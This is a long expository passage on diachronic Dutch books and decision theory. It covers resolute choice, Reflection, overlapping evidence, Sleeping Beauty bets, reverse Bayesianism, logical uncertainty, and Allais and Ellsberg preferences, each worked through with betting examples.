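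A resolute agent that did not buy the ticket on Monday must still refuse the dealer's offer on Thursday. The dealer offers $30 for a promise that the agent now expects to cost it $25, so refusing means giving up an expected $5. A defender of sophisticated choice will say that the agent should consider only what can still happen. McClennen rejects that principle. On his view, the plan itself gives the agent a reason to refuse, and an agent that recognises no such reason on Thursday can't secure on Monday the $0 that comes from neither buying nor selling.

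It also matters which plans the agent sticks to. Suppose that it was drunk on Monday when it valued the ticket at $50, and that $25 is its sober valuation. If it sticks to its plan to buy and keep the ticket, it loses $5 by relying on the valuation it made while drunk. An agent therefore needs some reason to trust one of its valuations before it resolves to ignore the other. Resolute choice has a different use for agents with unusual attitudes to risk, because their plans can be dynamically inconsistent even when nothing is wrong with their credences.

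### The choice that lets the belief change

Maher, who thinks that violating Reflection is not a fault, looks for the mistake in a choice made before either trade. Suppose someone can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if she calls it correctly and losing $2 otherwise. She gives heads a probability of 1/2, so she does not bet. She can take a free drug that will make her certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal probability and regardless of how the coin lands. If she had to satisfy Reflection, she would now expect the drug to make her right, so she ought to take it to win the dollar.

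She can see that after taking the drug she would bet on what is really a guess, with an expected result of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50. Her mistake would be taking the drug, not distrusting the beliefs it would give her.

Maher proves a general version of this. Other things being equal, an agent never does better in expectation by bringing about a change of belief that violates Reflection than by choosing an alternative that does not, and may do worse. Other things are not equal if the agent is rewarded for holding the belief. In Maher's example, a being grants eternal bliss to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly, which would be an excellent reason to take a drug that made one certain of it.

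They are also unequal if the agent would learn something useful along with the distortion. Suppose a man called Persi has a 90 percent chance of knowing how the coin will land, and anyone who talks to him becomes completely certain of what he says. His word doesn't justify complete certainty, so the change violates Reflection. Talking to him is still worthwhile, because the bet that follows has an expected result of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

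The agent with the third horse can work out how much it should pay to prevent its own change of belief. If it kept its nerve, it would buy the ticket for $40, keep it, and be $10 ahead by Monday's valuation. In the original tree it gets $0 instead, so on Monday it should pay up to $10 for anything that would hold its credence at 0.5. In the changed tree it loses $10, so it should pay up to $20. If it could have held its credence steady for less and didn't, that was its mistake. If it could neither do that nor bind itself to refuse the dealer, then in the changed tree it loses $10 without making a wrong choice all week.

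## Evidence that the original plan did not or could not list

In the earlier examples, the reports that an agent might receive formed a partition. The proof that a purchase is bad if the agent is certain to resell at a loss depends on such a partition, but some learning does not fit one. The possible reports may overlap, the agent may forget something or lose track of the day, or it may think of a possibility it had not listed.

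### Reports that overlap

A referee draws one of three balls, numbered 1, 2 and 3, with equal probability. He then tells the agent either "it is 1 or 2" or "it is 2 or 3", and he always tells the truth. Before the draw, the agent can buy a ticket that pays $60 if the ball is *not* number 2. The agent's credence that the ball is number 2 is 1/3, so the ticket is worth $40 to it.

If the referee says "1 or 2", an agent that conditionalizes on those words rules out ball 3 and has a credence of 1/2 in each of the others. If he says "2 or 3", its credence in 2 is again 1/2. Either way the ticket is now worth $30 to the agent, so it buys at $40 and sells at $30 whatever it hears, and the bookmaker can make $10 without knowing what the referee said.

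In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow uses bets of this form to show that conditionalization protects an agent when the possible reports form a partition, but can expose it to a guaranteed loss when they overlap. The problem doesn't require the agent to become certain of what it learns. If a brief glimpse makes the agent more confident of either "1 or 2" or "2 or 3", its credence in 2 rises in both cases.

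The agent can foresee the rise, so it might try to raise its credence in 2 now, as Reflection seems to require. But if it moves to 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the other balls, either report will raise it to 2/3. If it moves to 2/3, either report will raise it to 4/5. Only a credence of 0 or 1 would stay the same after either report, and neither makes sense for a ball drawn at random.

The trouble is that the agent has ignored how the referee came to say what he said. When the ball is number 2, both statements are true and he has to choose between them. Suppose he chooses each half the time. In 600 draws, he will say "1 or 2" about 300 times, 200 times because the ball is 1 and 100 times because it is 2. The credence in 2 after hearing "1 or 2" should therefore be 100/300, or 1/3, and the ticket is still worth $40. (The Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of the doors the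 contestant did not choose, has the same structure.)

A different referee might say "1 or 2" whenever it is true. Hearing "1 or 2" should then raise the agent's credence in 2 to 1/2, and hearing "2 or 3" should make the agent certain that the ball is 3. The ticket is worth $30 after the first report, which has probability 2/3, and $60 after the second, so its average value is $40. With this referee, the agent is right to sell for $30 after hearing "1 or 2". Gallow shows that in such cases there are infinitely many ways of updating that the bookmaker cannot exploit, each suited to a different habit of the referee.

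So the right credence can be 1/2 with one referee and 1/3 with another, even if the agent hears the same true words and starts with the same credences about the balls. Gallow calls this a contrastive view of evidence, because the right response depends on what else the agent might have learned. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually state it, depends only on the agent's earlier credences and what it did learn. Gallow concludes that the bets can't support the rule in that general form, because anyone who accepts the rule must allow that a rational agent can sometimes face a certain loss.

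### When the agent can't use the repair

The repair replaces "the ball is 1 or 2" with the stronger proposition "the referee *said* that the ball is 1 or 2". Matthias Hild recommended something like this for all overlapping evidence, and Miriam Schoenfield later endorsed the same rule. Gallow objects that if the agent notices which report it received, the things it might learn never really overlapped, since exactly one report was going to arrive. If it doesn't notice, the rule requires it to use information it doesn't have.

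Gallow's main example of someone learning a thing without learning that she has learned it comes from Timothy Williamson. A woman glances at a distant clock with no marks on its face and learns that the hand lies within a certain range. She also knows that her eyesight is imperfect, so if the hand were exactly at the end of a range, her glance would not have ruled out everything beyond that point. If she knew exactly which range her glance had established, she could therefore rule out its end, and she would then know more about the hand's position than she had learned from the glance.

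Lewis avoided the problem by supposing that an ideal agent's evidence describes her whole course of experience in full, so that any two possible bodies of evidence exclude each other. Gallow replies that someone doesn't learn that she can see 1,157 stars just by looking at the night sky. She might be a better inquirer if she counted them, but she would be irrational to become certain of the number without counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers restricting conditionalization to evidence that forms a partition, and notes that Lewis's ideal would leave the rule's status unclear for ordinary people.

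The agent with a racing ticket can usually make the repair, because it knows whether it has seen a report. The repair also works when no report arrives. If the horse's owner publishes good reports and hides bad ones, hearing nothing by Thursday is as discouraging as a bad report, so the agent may reasonably sell at a loss.

### The road to Shangri-La

In an example by Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). The guardians replace any memories of the sea journey with memories of the mountains, but leave a mountain traveller's memories alone. The traveller knows all this in advance.

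If the coin lands heads, the traveller is certain of heads while he is in the mountains. Arntzenius thinks the traveller's credence should return to 1/2 when he arrives, because he would remember mountains whichever way he had come. Arntzenius compares him with a passenger who never looked out of the window and so stayed at 1/2 throughout. Once they have arrived, neither seems to have better evidence than the other, but conditionalization would keep the traveller certain of heads. His case is also stranger than that of the woman who forgot her spaghetti dinner, because he has not lost any memories.

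A bookmaker who remembers the journey can exploit the traveller. On the road, the bookmaker sells him for $99 a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed the way it actually did, and in Shangri-La buys it back for $50. The traveller loses $49 whichever road he took. The scheme works only if the traveller doesn't look at the ticket or know the bookmaker's pattern of offers, since either would tell him how the coin landed. It therefore fails Skyrms's condition that the bookmaker reveal his strategy in advance.

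If the guardians also alter the bookmaker's memories, he must make the same offers in Shangri-La whichever road they took, and he can no longer guarantee a profit. Bets made before and after the journey are at even odds on a fair coin. On the road, the traveller knows the result, so he never pays for a losing ticket.

Schwarz disagrees with Arntzenius about the credence itself. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, he holds that someone who did come through the mountains should stay confident of it, even though he would have had the same evidence if he had come by sea. On this view, the traveller should refuse to sell a ticket on heads for $50. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the story to argue that an agent's evidence can include retained facts about the past, as well as how things seem to it now. For example, Weatherson knows that the Chicago White Sox won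 the 2005 World Series, and does not have to infer it from a present impression of remembering it.

Whether the resale in Shangri-La is a mistake therefore depends on what evidence the traveller's memory gives him. If it gives him only a present impression, $50 is a fair price, because a fair coin chose his road and he would have the same impression either way. If it preserves the facts he saw, he is selling his ticket for half its value.

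### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Losing track of time can have a similar effect. In a thought experiment, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday. A drug makes her forget each waking, so she can't tell which day it is. Adam Elga, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 2000, asked what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

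"Halfers" put the probability of heads at 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" put it at 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. A thirder's credence therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens, while a halfer's stays at 1/2. One would expect the bets to trap the thirder.

Hitchcock (2004) argued in *Beauty and the Bets* that they count against the halfer instead. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin landed tails. At each waking, he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 if it landed heads. Both prices are fair at a credence of 1/2.

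| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's ticket | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A thirder refuses the waking tickets, which are worth only $6.67 to her. But a bookmaker can still profit from the drop in her credence in heads. On Sunday he charges her $30 for a ticket that pays $60 if the coin landed heads, and on Monday he buys it back for $20, so she is certain to lose $10.

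According to Hitchcock, the two bookmakers differ because the second has to know what day it is, which Beauty does not. The first can take the drug, sleep and wake with her, and make the same offer every time. If the second had to do that, after tails he would pay her $20 on Monday and another $20 on Tuesday for promises that turn out to be worthless, and she would finish $10 ahead. Keeping the bookmaker ignorant by having an assistant lock him out on Tuesdays isn't enough, because the schedule of offers still depends on information that Beauty lacks.

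Hitchcock's distinction does not settle the dispute about Beauty. In *When betting odds and credences come apart* (2006), Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued that her credences need not match her fair betting odds. The *Encyclopedia*'s reason is that one of the tickets in these schemes is offered only when it is sure to lose. Anyone who knows that a losing bet on a fair coin will count double should refuse even odds, but she can keep her credence of 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, also by Schwarz, cites Joseph Halpern's proof that a thirder can be Dutch-booked too, and argues that such Dutch books don't show Beauty to be irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

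Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, rejected Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism but had other doubts about Hitchcock's bets and offered a new set, in which someone tells Beauty on Monday what day it is before she bets. A halfer who follows David Lewis gives 1/2 to heads on waking and divides the other 1/2 between the two tails wakings, so when she learns that it is Monday, she raises her credence in heads to 2/3. She sold the $60 heads ticket for $30 on Sunday and will now buy it back for $40. The announcement comes exactly once however the coin landed, so the number of bets does not depend on the coin. The bets do not work against "double halfers", who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 even after they hear the day.

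### Counting the other waking

Draper and Pust doubted Hitchcock's bets because a halfer might treat her choice now as evidence of what she chooses at her other waking. For such a halfer, accepting means gaining $10 if the coin landed heads and losing $20 if it landed tails, an average loss of $5, so she refuses. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, reports a proof by Briggs that such halfers are safe from Dutch books, as are thirders who ignore this evidence. He then shows that the proof depends on Beauty having the same information at every waking.

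In Conitzer's version, Sleeping Beauty wakes on both days. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not a grey one, she can pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains $22 on the Sunday ticket and loses $24 on the Monday one. If it is the opposite colour, she loses $20 on the Sunday ticket and gains $9 on each of the other two. She loses $2 overall in both cases.

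Halfers and thirders should agree that in a white room her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. Judged on its own, the second ticket is then worth $22, so she should refuse to pay $24. But if she assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room, accepting looks worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. Conitzer traces the mistake to biased selection. Being in a white room rules out the one sequence in which a black-room ticket loses, so she counts that ticket only where it wins. The error is in how she values the bet, not in her credences.

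Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to bets of fixed size. He has Beauty bet fractions of her wealth without knowing how much she has. She accepts a bet only if it would increase her wealth in the long run. To check this, she takes the factor by which each outcome would multiply her wealth, raises it to the power of that outcome's probability, and multiplies the results together.

Suppose a halfer starts with $900. On Sunday she accepts a bet that doubles her money on tails and loses her slightly over a third of it on heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts a bet that increases her money by half on heads and loses her slightly under a third of it on tails. If the coin lands heads, her money falls to just under $600 and then rises to just under $900. If it lands tails, her money rises to $1,800, then falls to about $1,200 and then to about $800. She ends with less than she started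 with either way, although each bet passed her test.

A thirder gives tails twice the weight of heads on waking, so she refuses the second bet. Abramowitz proves that no scheme of this kind can guarantee her a loss if the experimenter fixes the waking bet in advance and offers it at every waking. Whatever bets she accepts, the factors by which her wealth changes after heads and after tails multiply to more than 1, so she ends up richer in at least one of the two cases. A halfer could reach the same decisions by counting both of the tails bets before accepting either. Betting by fractions removes the assumption that Beauty values money linearly, but it leaves open Bradley and Leitgeb's question of whether her odds reveal her credence.

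### A possibility nobody had thought of

On Monday an agent thinks its horse is equally likely to win or lose, and pays $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it wins. On Thursday the agent realizes for the first time that the stewards might abandon the race, in which case the ticket pays nothing. It gives this a probability of 0.2. The agent can't use conditionalization to work out what to do next, because it had no earlier credence in an abandoned race.

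In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones fall, but their ratios stay the same. Conditionalization also preserves ratios, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them. A win and a defeat were equally likely before, so each now has a probability of 0.4. The ticket is now worth $40, so the agent should sell it if a dealer offers $42, at a loss of $3.

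Selling the ticket reverses the bet, but it need not depart from the agent's plan. Even if the plan was to keep the ticket after a good report, the agent never compared keeping with selling in a case where the stewards might call off the race. A bookmaker who expected the agent to discover this could have sold the agent tickets on both a win and a defeat for $50 each and bought both back for $40, but only by knowing about a possibility the agent had not considered.

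Philosophers dispute whether the ratios must stay fixed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson accept the rule under the assumptions its defenders make, but deny that rationality requires it in general, because noticing a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose an agent knows that its horse runs badly in mud, and it occurs to the agent that the track might be muddy. A win then becomes less likely relative to a defeat, although the agent has observed nothing new.

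In Mahtani's counterexample, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat shared by Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. She treats "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" as equivalent until it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If both claims keep their old ratio to "the landlord is singing", they remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for another tenant singing. So she has to choose which old ratio to preserve, and her old credences don't determine which.

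An agent can also prepare for surprises by reserving some credence for "something I have not thought of". Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents that are aware of their own unawareness. If the agent knows from experience that late discoveries usually lower the value of its tickets, it should pay less than $50 on Monday. If it still pays the full price after twenty such resales, it can be blamed for that, though not for missing any one possibility.

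### Prices that change because of a proof

A price can also change because the agent has worked something out. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if 8,051 is a prime number. The agent knows that about one in nine numbers of this size is prime, and sees that 8,051 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 0.42. It buys the ticket for $40. Later it notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97, so the ticket is worthless and the agent would now sell it at any price.

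Standard probability theory cannot represent this case, because it requires a credence of zero in anything logically impossible, and the agent's $40 was a certain loss from the start. L. J. Savage raised the difficulty himself in 1967, remarking that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if that cost more than the prize. In the same year, Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, which counts as possible whatever the person does not *know* to be false. Before finding the factors, the agent could treat "8,051 is prime" as possible by that standard.

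The *Encyclopedia* explains why it is awkward to call the earlier credence irrational. If the agent had to post a price and a bookmaker who knew the answer then chose which side to take, $42 would be sure to lose, whereas a blind guess of $0 or $100 might be right. Yet $42 reflects the agent's evidence better than either guess. The bookmaker needs knowledge that the agent lacks, but the *Encyclopedia* points out that this does not make the agent's credences consistent, because whether beliefs are logically inconsistent doesn't depend on what anyone knows. One can therefore call the agent inconsistent by the ideal standard and still think the agent reasonable. Pettigrew's standard gives a similar result to Hacking's because it counts only losses that occur in every world that is possible as far as the agent knows.

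A limited reasoner can still satisfy a version of the martingale condition by treating the result of a calculation as a report. Suppose the agent is about to test whether 7 divides 8,051 and assigns a probability of 1/7 that it does. If 7 does divide it, the ticket is worthless. If not, the agent's credence that the number is prime should rise from 0.42 to 0.49. Since 6/7 × 0.49 = 0.42, the expected price equals the current price, even though one of the two results is mathematically impossible. An agent that expects the calculation to lower the price on average should lower it before calculating.

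The agent should also avoid losses it can already see, such as paying $110 for a pair of tickets, one on "prime" and one on "not prime", when it knows they will pay $100 in total. Once it has found the number's factors, it should revise its old price.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, sets a long-run standard for an imagined market that prices mathematical claims and revises those prices as proofs arrive. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly, and the market meets the standard if none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the standard, though it is far too slow to use, and proves that its prices come to satisfy an approximate martingale condition, meaning that its current estimate approaches the average of its predicted later estimates. The standard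 rules out only unlimited profits over an endless series of trades, so a market can meet it despite any number of early mistakes. It therefore cannot be used to judge whether $40 was a sensible price for the ticket on 8,051.

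## Preferences that overturn a plan when beliefs are updated correctly

An agent that conditionalizes without error, forgets nothing and foresees every possible report may still abandon its plan if it ranks gambles by something other than expected value. With the first horse, conditionalizing was enough to keep the agent to its plan because the agent maximised expected value.

### A gamble in two stages

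Many people prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this pair of choices famous in 1979, building on examples that Maurice Allais had published in 1953.

No agent that maximises expected utility has both preferences. Let u be the value the agent puts on each sum, with u($0) = 0. The first preference requires 0.20 × u($4,000) to be more than 0.25 × u($3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000), which contradicts the second preference, for the certain $3,000. Ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the two preferences together. An agent that values money by its square root takes the certain $3,000, since 54.8 is more than 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. But it also prefers the 25 percent chance of $3,000, by 13.7 to 12.6.

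Now suppose the agent first enters a draw that it has a 25 percent chance of surviving. If it survives, it can choose either $3,000 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Otherwise it gets nothing. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives the agent a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20 percent chance of $4,000, while planning to take the $3,000 gives it a 25 percent chance of $3,000. It therefore plans to gamble. But if it survives, it prefers the certain $3,000.

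The agent updates its beliefs correctly throughout. If it plans to gamble, its credence that it will win $4,000 is 0.20 before the draw and either 0.80 or 0 afterwards. Since 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.20, the martingale condition holds.

To measure the change of mind in money, suppose the agent values a chance p of a prize at (p + p²)/2 times the prize, and that paying a fee lowers this value by the amount of the fee.

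| Gamble | Weight on the prize | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.12 | $480 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.15625 | $468.75 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.72 | $2,880 |
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | $3,000 |

The agent starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if the agent survives the draw. For $5, a dealer will exchange this for a ticket that gives the agent an 80 percent chance of $4,000 if it survives. The agent accepts, because the new ticket is worth $11.25 more to it. If it survives, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for $100. The agent accepts again, because it would have $2,900 after the fee, and it values the 80 percent chance of $4,000 at only $2,880. It then has its original ticket back and is $105 poorer than if it had never traded. If it doesn't survive, it is $5 poorer.

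### Which assumptions conflict

The derivation of the reversal uses three assumptions:

- *carrying out plans*: the agent does at each later point what the plan it ranked best at the start prescribes;
- *ignoring what can no longer happen*: a survivor chooses as it would if someone had simply offered it the same two options, with no draw beforehand;
- *indifference to staging*: the agent cares only about the overall probability of each prize, not about how many draws produce it.

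An agent offered the choice afresh takes the certain $3,000. If it ignores what can no longer happen, it will also take the $3,000 after surviving the draw. If it also carries out its plans, taking the $3,000 must be the plan it ranked best before the draw. And if it doesn't care whether a gamble is resolved in one stage or two, it must prefer a 25 percent chance of $3,000 to a 20 percent chance of $4,000, which it does not. An agent with the original pair of preferences must therefore violate at least one of these three conditions.

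An agent with these preferences can give up carrying out plans, as the naive agent above did. A sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choice, refuses the $5 exchange because it knows it would later pay to undo it. It avoids the sure loss but is left with a ticket worth $468.75 when it would rather have one worth $480. It would pay up to $11.25 to make a binding choice before hearing whether it has survived. Good's theorem that free information never hurts does not apply to this agent because the theorem assumes expected utility.

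An agent that gives up indifference to staging can work backwards, treating the second gamble as a prize worth $2,880. A 25 percent chance of that prize is worth 0.15625 × $2,880 = $450, less than the $468.75 for the same chance of $3,000, so the agent plans from the start to take the $3,000 and never changes its mind. But it values a 20 percent chance of $4,000 at $480 in one draw and $450 in two, so it should pay up to $30 to have the two draws combined into one.

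### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used this conflict to argue that rational agents do not have such preferences. According to Levi, Hammond thought theorists could settle much of their disagreement about rational choice by working out what it means to value acts by their consequences.

Hammond restated the argument in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), starting from a rule that prescribes acceptable choices at every decision point of a tree. He imposed three conditions on it. The rule must cover every finite decision tree that is logically possible. What it prescribes at a given point must be the same whether that point is part of a larger tree or the beginning of a tree of its own. And if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, the rule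 must lead to the same distributions in both. Hammond calls this last condition consequentialism. (Many economists now use the word for ignoring what can no longer happen, which is closer to his condition on smaller and larger trees.)

In one tree, the draw comes first and a survivor then chooses between a certain $3,000 and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. In another, the agent chooses once, between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Both trees make the same two distributions available, so the rule must lead to the same one in each. The survivor's choice must also match the choice in a tree that begins at that point. An agent that takes the certain $3,000 there must therefore prefer the 25 percent chance of $3,000 to the 20 percent chance of $4,000.

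The same reasoning works for any gambles and any first-stage probability. It yields the *independence axiom*, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Hammond proved that his three conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence. They don't imply expected utility, because an agent could care first about its chance of the best outcome and use its chance of the second best only to break ties. Adding a continuity condition, so that choices don't jump when probabilities change very slightly, excludes this case and gives expected utility.

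Hammond considers it almost a tautology that a choice should be the same in the smaller tree and the larger one. At a decision point, the agent faces only what lies ahead, so an earlier recommendation is irrelevant. He allows an exception for an agent that cares about keeping its resolutions, but then having kept them should count as part of the consequence. He also admits that consequentialism can become a tautology if everything that matters counts as a consequence.

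This openness weakens the argument somewhat. If consequences can include the risks an agent ran along the way, then "$3,000 for certain" and "$3,000 after surviving a draw" are different prizes, and the agent's original preferences need not conflict with expected utility. To rule out those preferences, Hammond needs a separate reason to hold that only the money matters.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) bases the case on mistakes the agent could have foreseen. It takes an example from Savage, who had found his own answers to Allais's questions violated independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference looks small. But if he already had the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio. Similarly, the drop from 25 to 20 percent looks small until the agent survives the draw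 and sees it as a drop from certainty to 80 percent.

The example supports Hammond only if the later view is more accurate. The man with the car is probably right that $93.85 is too much for a radio. But it is less obvious that a survivor judges the gamble more accurately than it did before the draw, when it could compare the chances of every outcome.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied by rejecting the assumption that agents should ignore what can no longer happen. He describes the usual approach as "snipping" the decision tree just before the current choice, throwing the rest away and applying the original preferences to what is left. An agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to do this, because how much it values one part of a gamble depends on the other parts. For such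 an agent, a risk it has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant.

Machina illustrates this with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, but Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, since she said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If she ignored the branch of the decision tree in which Benjamin wins, she would have to agree, and would keep tossing forever. She can sensibly answer that he has already had his chance.

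On this view, the survivor still counts the 75 percent risk that it ran. It compares the whole gambles, worth $480 and $468.75, as it did before the draw, and so takes the 80 percent chance as planned. The dealer can't sell it the $100 exchange. McClennen's resolute agent would follow the plan because it had adopted it, whereas the survivor does so because it still prefers the gamble when the earlier risk is included.

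One drawback is that two agents with the same tastes, credences and options may choose differently. An agent that has survived the draw takes the gamble, while one that faced no draw takes the $3,000. It is also unclear how much of its past the agent has to consider. If the draw counts, so presumably do last year's investments, and an agent that had to recall every risk of its life before each choice could hardly choose at all. The mother has a good reason to count the past draw, because fairness to Benjamin depends on whether he had a chance. It is harder to say why an agent choosing between gambles should give weight to the 75 percent of cases in which it would have won nothing.

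### Buchak's risk-weighted agent

Lara Buchak defends the original preferences differently. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that an agent's utilities and credences don't fix how it should combine them, and that some agents reasonably give extra weight to how badly things might turn out. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* represents this with a function r. An agent values a gamble with two outcomes at the utility of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the difference in utility between them, where p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. The rule behind the prices above, (p + p²)/2, is another possible r, which gives any chance p between 0 and 1 a weight lower than p.

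Buchak holds that the agent's plan and later choice do not show that its attitude to risk is irrational. A sophisticated agent with this attitude can avoid the sure loss by refusing the $5 exchange, and a resolute agent can avoid it by refusing the $100 exchange. She also accepts that such agents may turn down free information. In 2010 she argued that deciding without looking at more evidence can be rational when the risk of being misled outweighs what the evidence would add.

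The agent's critics will reply that a sophisticated agent can be willing to pay $11.25 to make its choice before hearing the result of the draw, even though that information would be free and accurate. Whether this is a failure depends on what the agent ultimately wants. If it wants only money, its attitude to gambles is a means to that end, and seems a poor one if it makes the agent pay to stay uninformed. If it also cares about the shape of the gambles themselves, the draw changes something it cares about, so its preference may change.

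A further difficulty is that the agent's choices depend on how many gambles it considers together. Suppose someone offers it an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. It values this at −$100 + 0.375 × $250 = −$6.25 and declines. But it values a package of 100 such gambles, with independent outcomes, at about $2,150, because large losses over the whole package are very unlikely. The package's expected payoff is $2,500. An agent that judges the gambles one at a time therefore gives up a package for which it would gladly pay $2,000. If it judges them together, its attitude to risk makes little difference, and it chooses much as an agent that maximises expected value would. Buchak's theory matters more for large gambles that the agent won't face again, such as a risky operation.

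### An urn with unknown proportions

In the draw, the agent knew all the probabilities, but a similar problem arises when some are unknown, as in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn. The urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a bet on a colour pays $90 if the ball is that colour.

Economists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 model, an agent has a set of priors, the probability assignments it considers possible before learning anything. It judges each bet by the prior under which that bet does worst. Here the set contains every assignment that gives red a probability of 1/3.

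| Bet | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| red | always 30 balls in 90 | $30 |
| black | no black balls | $0 |
| red or yellow | no yellow balls | $30 |
| black or yellow | always 60 balls in 90 | $60 |

The agent would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences could explain both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite.

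Suppose a referee now announces that the ball is not yellow, and the agent updates each prior by conditionalization. If the urn holds b black balls, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 (all 60 are black) and 1 (none are). The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is therefore worth $30 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so the agent prefers red. But before the announcement it preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and those are now bets on black and on red, so its preference between them has reversed.

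The agent changes its mind because yellow no longer offsets a shortage of black. Black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3 however the 60 balls are divided, so a shortage of one means more of the other. After the announcement, a shortage of black only lowers the chance that a bet on black will win.

A dealer can exploit this as he exploited the draw. If the agent starts with the bet on "red or yellow", it will pay $5 to exchange it for "black or yellow". If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $5 to change back. It always ends up with the payoff of its original bet, minus $5 or $10.

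### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that consequences like these are a reason to doubt that Ellsberg's preferences are rational. They set out the examples in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, and apply a test that Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves proposed. Under this test, a choice is rational for an agent who would not regret it after someone explained it without giving the agent any new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that an agent who understood the dynamic consequences of these preferences would be embarrassed by them.

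Suppose first that the agent carries out its plans. It will bet on red or black if the ball isn't yellow. Before the draw, it can pay a fee to also receive $90 if the ball is yellow. If the fee is $27, the best plan is to pay it and bet on black, which is worth $60 − $27 = $33. If the fee is $33, that plan is worth $27, so the agent does better to skip the fee and bet on red, which is worth $30. When the referee says "not yellow", an agent that paid the fee therefore bets on black, while one that didn't pay bets on red. They have the same evidence about the same urn, and the fee is now a sunk cost, which economics teachers tell their students to ignore.

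Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, thinks the example is less compelling than it looks. The fee affects the later bet only by determining which plan is best. If the fee were zero and the agent found itself in one situation or the other, its later bets would still differ in the same way, depending on whether yellow would have paid $90 or nothing. The agent is responding to a prize it might have won, as Machina's survivor responds to a risk it might not have survived, rather than making the ordinary mistake of trying to recover its money.

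Suppose instead that the agent ignores what can no longer happen and predicts its own choices. It can choose between red and black now or after the announcement, and whichever it chooses, it will also receive $90 if the ball is yellow. If it chooses now, it gets "black or yellow", worth $60. If it waits, it knows it will choose red, so waiting is worth only $30. It should therefore pay up to $30 to choose before hearing the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because the usual reason for taking ambiguity seriously is that the agent lacks reliable information. They also say that a statistician who chose to ignore some of the available data should be embarrassed.

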